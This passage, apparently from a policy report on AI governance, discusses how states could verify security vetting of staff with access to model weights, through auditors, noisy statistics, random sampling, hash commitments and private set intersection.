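The host state would also refuse some access outright. Auditors would see the certificate in the table instead of an intelligence agency's assessment of a researcher. An undercover counterintelligence officer could be listed by code like other staff, provided the lab had put her through the same checks.

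As a compromise in suspicious cases, a cleared citizen of the host state could open the file and answer a few questions that the two states had agreed on in advance, such as whether the assessor recorded a foreign contact that appears in a travel report. The auditor would learn a little about the assessor's judgments without reading them, but the citizen might lie out of loyalty to her country. I expect the verifying state would value this mainly as protection against a careless lab.

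### Would a rival believe an American auditor?

The United States began setting up its own outside checks on AI labs in 2026. That September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. MeriTalk (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. A government task force had 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology.

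Two US states have also taken up auditing. AB 1405, introduced in California in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol in a public register and let people report misconduct by registered auditors. The register could help a foreign state verifying a lab's vetting find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about her, but it would not make her independent of the lab that pays her. An Illinois measure would go further by requiring frontier developers to obtain outside audits from 2028. A legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary promise, and Illinois might hold a lab accountable for misleading its auditor.

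| Arrangement | What it adds | What a rival would still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor at the six companies that signed | Companies can walk away, and Washington oversees the accord |
| California register | Public information about auditors | Enrolment does not prove competence or independence |
| Illinois duty | Audits that developers cannot simply decline | American auditors would answer to American authorities |

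All of these arrangements mainly concern the safety of AI systems. An audit would cover vetting only if the auditor treated personnel security as part of the lab's safety controls, and even then it might examine only the written policy.

Beijing would also notice that Jay Clayton, whom MeriTalk identifies as the director of national intelligence, heads the task force. NSPM-11 instructed the director to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI. Even if the auditors were honest, Chinese officials reading their reports would have to consider what American intelligence wanted them to believe. Washington would have much the same doubts about a Chinese auditor.

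A rival state might still believe an unfavourable report. If an American auditor reported that a lab had let twelve people access the weights before their checks were complete, she would embarrass her client and her country, and she would have no obvious reason to invent the finding. A clean report would be less convincing, particularly if the lab chose the auditor and could replace her.

Domestic audits would be more useful if the international office used them as the basis for its own review. The domestic auditor would examine all sixty records under American law, and the international team would review her working papers, with names covered, and repeat some of her checks. ICAO tests a government's own inspectors in a similar way. Fewer foreigners would handle the records, and the verifying state could compare the domestic auditor's conclusions with those of a team it had helped to choose.

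## Aggregate figures, samples and encrypted matching

An outside auditor has to enter the lab and read information about individual staff, even if codes replace their names. A host state that refused to allow this might offer statistics instead. The lab would publish totals about its vetting every quarter, without anyone from abroad seeing individual records.

The examples here use a larger lab than before, in which 200 people can copy or move the model weights. Its report for March contains three figures:

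- The lab has vetted all 200 people with weight access.
- It has refused 10 of the 210 people it considered for that access, or just under 5 percent.
- The average time since a person's last review is 7.5 months.

The average time since review could hide a serious failure. If the lab reviewed 190 people six months ago and the other ten three years ago, the average is still 7.5 months. Under the SL5 draft's 13-month rule, those ten would be almost two years overdue. A count of overdue reviews would be much more useful.

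### Why a refusal rate reveals little about spies

A refusal rate of 5 percent is hard to interpret. It could mean that the assessors are lax, or that recruiters put forward only people likely to pass. Strict vetting can also lower the rate, because people with something to hide may not apply.

The best-known worked example of the problem is in the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In it, 10,000 hypothetical government employees, ten of whom are spies, take a polygraph test. The example assumes that the test is more accurate than the research supports. The examiners can set the test either to catch most spies or to avoid accusing loyal people.

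| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Total who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Failure rate | 16.1% | 0.4% |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The first setting wrongly flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches, while the second misses eight of the ten spies.

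If the ten spies were replaced with loyal employees, roughly 1,600 of the 10,000 would fail at the first setting instead of 1,606, because about 16 percent of loyal people fail. An outsider who saw only the failure rate would see 16 percent in both cases. If 200 people at the lab took the same test, about 32 would fail, and chance alone would often move that number by five in either direction. One spy among the 200 would raise the expected number by less than one.

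Vetting at an AI lab involves much more than a polygraph, and a thorough background investigation may well be more accurate. But spies are rare, so an investigation would have to be extremely accurate for most of the people it fails to be spies. If it caught eight of ten spies in a staff of 10,000, it could wrongly fail at most seven of the 9,990 loyal employees. The lab also can't report what share of spies it catches, because it doesn't know how many passed.

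*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes polygraphs in a catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, and argues that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. The National Research Council also thought that agencies should use a failed test only as a reason to look more closely. A lab could probably manage 32 such investigations, but no more accurate test exists to settle each case. The Council also warned that agencies that trust the polygraph too much may relax their other precautions.

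Publishing the refusal rate could also distort it. If the verifying state treated a low rate as a warning sign, the lab could raise the rate by considering a few candidates it always meant to refuse.

### How totals can identify a person

Comparing two sets of totals can expose a person whom a single set usually would not. Suppose the quarterly report also gives the number of people the lab approved with conditions, such as regular financial statements. In March, 200 people have weight access and 14 of them have conditions. In May, the lab announces on its website that it has hired a particular storage engineer. In June, the totals are 201 and 15, which suggests that the engineer was approved with conditions.

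If a foreign intelligence service knows that nobody else joined or left the group, and assumes that nobody else's conditions changed, it can work out that the engineer has access to the weights and that the assessor found some problem in her background. A recruiter could use both facts, even though the report never named her.

High turnover would make this harder, since the totals would reflect several arrivals and departures at once. But people often announce new jobs online, so an intelligence service could identify many of the people who had joined or left.

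The lab could round its totals to the nearest ten. The number with access would then be 200 in both reports, but the number with conditions would jump from 10 to 20, because 14 rounds down and 15 rounds up. Anyone who knew that only one person had joined could recover the exact figures. Always rounding down would fix this case but fail in the same way when the total rose from 19 to 20. Rounding would also remove information that the verifying state needs most, since a lab with four unvetted people would report zero.

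A lab can also add a random number (noise) to each total before publishing it. The usual mathematical standard for this is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and the lab chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

With ε at 0.5, the factor is 1.65. If the lab draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, the usual choice for counts, the published total will be within about six of the true one 95 percent of the time, so a true total of 15 would normally appear as something between 9 and 21. A foreign service that had put the chance that the engineer had conditions at 50 percent could raise that estimate to at most 62 percent.

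The protection weakens with each new report. After four quarterly reports, each with fresh noise, the factor could reach 1.65 to the fourth power, or about 7.4, and the foreign service could become up to 88 percent sure.

Noise also makes the figures less useful to the verifying state. If the published number of unvetted people could be off by six, the state can't tell whether a lab vetted everyone or missed five people. If an inspector later found those five, a dishonest lab could blame the noise. It would make more sense for the lab to publish exact totals for its own failures, such as missed steps and overdue reviews, because these reflect mainly on the lab, and to leave out totals for what its assessors found, such as conditions, which reflect on the people who have them.

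### How many records to check

The lab writes its own report, so someone would have to check it against the records. Suppose the lab claims to have vetted all 200 people but never vetted ten of them. An auditor from the kind of international office described earlier chooses 51 records at random and looks for dated proof of each step.

She will miss the problem only if all ten unvetted people are among the 149 whose records she leaves closed. The chance that the first of them is in that group is 149 out of 200. If so, 148 closed records remain among the other 199, so the chance for the second is 148 out of 199. Continuing to the tenth person gives:

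(149/200) × (148/199) × (147/198) × … × (140/191) ≈ 0.049

The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. With a sample of 50, the chance would be just under 95 percent.

If the lab left only one person unvetted, an auditor who opens 51 of the 200 records has a 51/200 chance, or about 26 percent, of opening that person's record.

| People the lab never vetted | Chance that 51 records include at least one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
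|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 51 |
| 5 | 77% | 90 |
| 2 | 45% | 155 |
| 1 | 26% | 190 |

A modest sample is thus likely to reveal widespread neglect but miss a single exception. Repeated sampling improves the odds of finding that exception slowly. If the auditor drew a fresh sample of 51 records every quarter and the lab never corrected the gap, she would have a 69 percent chance of finding the one person within a year and would need eleven quarters to pass 95 percent.

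Two hundred people is few enough that an auditor could check every record if the host state let her. Sampling would expose fewer people to her but leave her less certain, so the two states would have to decide how much certainty to give up. They might reasonably let her check the dates for all 200, since dates reveal little, and check the underlying proof for only a sample.

They would also need a way to choose the sample that neither side could influence. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes one for nuclear missiles. A state declares its silos in encrypted form, and public random numbers determine which ones it must show to be empty. The parties to an AI agreement could name in advance a public source of random numbers and a rule for turning its next result into record numbers. The lab and the auditor would then learn at the same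 moment which records the lab must produce.

Even opening all 200 records would not catch an infiltrator whose vetting file is complete.

### Sealing the list in advance

Random selection does little good if the lab can repair a record after learning that the auditor has chosen it. Sending the auditor a sealed copy of the vetting log every month would prevent this, but the copy might leak. A cryptographic commitment makes any later change to the log detectable, and the log doesn't have to leave the lab.

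*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes such a system for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose military targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once but reveal it one site at a time.

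The method depends on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find two texts that produce the same string.

1. It writes a record for each of the 200 people, in two layers. The outer layer contains a code and the date of each vetting step. The inner layer contains the name and other details.
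2. It adds a long random number to each layer. Without one, the verifying state could guess likely contents, such as the names on LinkedIn, hash each guess and look for a match. The lab also adds a random number from the verifying state, which proves that it sealed the list after receiving that number.
3. It hashes the inner layer, puts the result in the outer layer, and hashes that.
4. It arranges the 200 hashes in a row, fills the row up to 256 with dummy entries, and hashes them in pairs. It then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
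5. It sends that one string to the verifying state.

When the random draw picks record 137, the lab shows the auditor that record's outer layer and eight other hashes from the tree. She repeats the hashing and checks that the result matches the string the lab sent. If the lab had changed even one date after sealing the list, she would get a different string. She learns nothing about the other records, and she doesn't see the name behind record 137 unless the lab also opens the inner layer.

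The lab would repeat this every quarter. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each new commitment include a signed hash of the previous one, so that a party can't later deny or replace part of its history. They also suggest a remedy for distrust of the mathematics itself: each side could propose a hash function it trusts, and the system could combine them so that it stays secure as long as one of them is secure.

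A commitment proves that the lab hasn't changed the list, but the list may have been false from the start. Harack and colleagues point out that an escrow could contain a lie if nobody opens any of it. They recommend opening entries at random or letting the other side choose which ones to open. A small disclosure can then support claims about a much larger set of data, within the limits of the sampling table above.

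Omissions are harder to find. The North Korean design gives each of 151,200 grid locations its own place in the tree. If the United States saw something suspicious at one of them, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there. An undeclared site would trigger a special inspection.

Account numbers on a computer system could serve the same purpose as the coordinates of a missile site. A lab could give every possible account number its own place in the tree. An auditor who found an unfamiliar account in the access logs could then require the lab to show that the account belonged to someone it had declared and vetted. This would expose a 201st person without revealing anyone's name, but only on systems that the lab had declared. Satellites that can photograph missile sites can't show who has a password.

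Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, could reduce the need to open records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines such proofs with cryptographic commitments to track warheads and show that a state is keeping to treaty limits. A lab could perhaps use the same combination to prove that all 200 sealed records contain a review date from the past 13 months. This would cover every record instead of a sample of 51. But it would prove only what the lab had written, so an auditor would still have to check some of the dates against evidence that the reviews took place.

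### Comparing the staff with a list of suspects

The verifying state's intelligence service may have a list of people it suspects of working for a third country. One of the 200 could be on that list without the lab's assessors knowing. But the state won't share the list with the lab, which won't share its staff list either.

Private set intersection lets two parties compare their lists without showing them to each other. In one common version, the exchange would go like this:

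1. The two sides agree on what identifies a person, such as a passport number and date of birth, and on a public rule that turns this information into a large number.
2. The lab raises each of its 200 numbers to a secret power and sends the results in random order.
3. The verifying state raises those results to its own secret power. It also raises the numbers for its 1,000 suspects to that power and sends them to the lab.
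4. The lab raises the 1,000 numbers to its secret power, shuffles them and returns them.
5. The verifying state now has two lists to which both sides have applied their secret powers. It counts the entries that appear on both.

This works because the order of the powers makes no difference. If a person's number is 2 and the secret powers are 3 and 5, cubing 2 and then raising the result to the fifth power gives 32,768, and so does raising 2 to the fifth power and then cubing the result. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that neither side can feasibly recover the other's secret power or the original entries.

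Each side learns how long the other's list is. The verifying state also learns how many of its suspects have weight access, but not which ones, because the lab shuffled their entries.

The lab could defeat the comparison by leaving someone off its list. The two states could require it to use the list it had sealed, and cryptographers have methods for proving that it did, but the sealed list might have the same omission. The comparison would also miss an agent with a false identity, or one who had renewed her passport, because an exact comparison would not link her new passport number to the old one.

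The verifying state could also cheat by entering one real engineer and 999 invented people. If the count came back as one, it would know that the engineer had access to the weights. *AnonPSI* (2023) explains that the size of an overlap can reveal whether a particular person is in it, especially when the overlap is small, and presents ways to make such attacks more efficient. If the lab skipped the shuffle and revealed which entries matched, the state could enter all 5,000 of the company's employees as suspects and receive the 200 names it was not supposed to have.

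The agreement could limit the number of comparisons and make the verifying state commit to its list beforehand. An auditor could then open a few entries to check that the people listed were genuine suspects. But the verifying state would have to explain why it suspected them, which it had hoped to avoid.

Adding noise doesn't solve the problem either. *PrivacyGo* (2025), a system for measuring advertising, adds dummy entries to both lists to disguise the size of the overlap, but acknowledges that a dishonest party could recover the true size by skipping that step. An error of six may not matter to an advertiser counting thousands of shared customers, but it would make the result useless to a state that wants to know whether the answer is zero or one.

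Even if the verifying state acted honestly, most matches would be mistakes, for the same reason that most people who fail a polygraph are loyal. If one lab employee in 1,000 is an agent, and the state's list includes half of all agents and 1 percent of loyal staff, checking 200 employees would produce an average of 0.1 correct matches and two false ones. About 20 of every 21 matches would therefore point to an innocent person.

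The verifying state would then have to decide whether to warn the host state that a suspect works in the lab. Harack and colleagues describe how states hesitate to reveal violations they have discovered through spying, because disclosure may expose their methods or sources. A warning would lead the host state to ask how the verifying state knew. If the suspicion came from an informant inside the third country's intelligence service, protecting the informant might matter more than protecting the lab. The host state might also suspect a trick to make it remove a good engineer. And the verifying state would leave its own agents off the list, although the host state would most like to find them.

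Governments use a related method against financial crime. FCInet, a network of tax and financial-crime investigators, uses software called ma3tch to turn each agency's data into coded filters. The agencies can compare these filters without putting their records in a central database. FIU.net, which connects the EU's financial intelligence units, also has a ma3tch function. IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live* describes it as a search that returns only a hit or no hit. An investigator who gets a hit can ask the other agency about it through the same network.

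These systems show that agencies in different countries can routinely run encrypted or coded comparisons. But these agencies are pursuing the same criminals, and they have little reason to probe each other's files or conceal a match. Two states that suspect each other of spying on their AI labs would have reason to do both.

### How far the research has got

The mathematical components are mature. Hash functions protect much of the internet, and companies already use private set intersection. But their use between rival states, particularly on lists of people, is largely untested. The North Korean escrow and the warhead system are proposals, and no state appears to have relied on either in a treaty.

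Research on verifying AI agreements has focused on computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record evidence of the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses tools that would let several governments jointly approve a training run by cryptographic signature, and reports that no prototype exists. Scher's catalogue also covers people, through interviews, resident auditors and compliance statements signed by several employees, but none of its 28 entries is an encrypted comparison of staff lists.

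Even the better-studied tools are not yet ready for use. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research and development. A year later, Harack and colleagues described work on AI verification as a whole as "in its infancy". A system for comparing staff with suspected agents would probably take longer, because two intelligence services would have to agree on the software and trust each other's inputs.

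A sealed vetting log would be much easier to introduce. A lab could start now, without a treaty or new technology, by publishing one short string each month. If its government later signed an agreement, the lab could prove what its records had contained years earlier, before anyone had a reason to alter them for an inspector.
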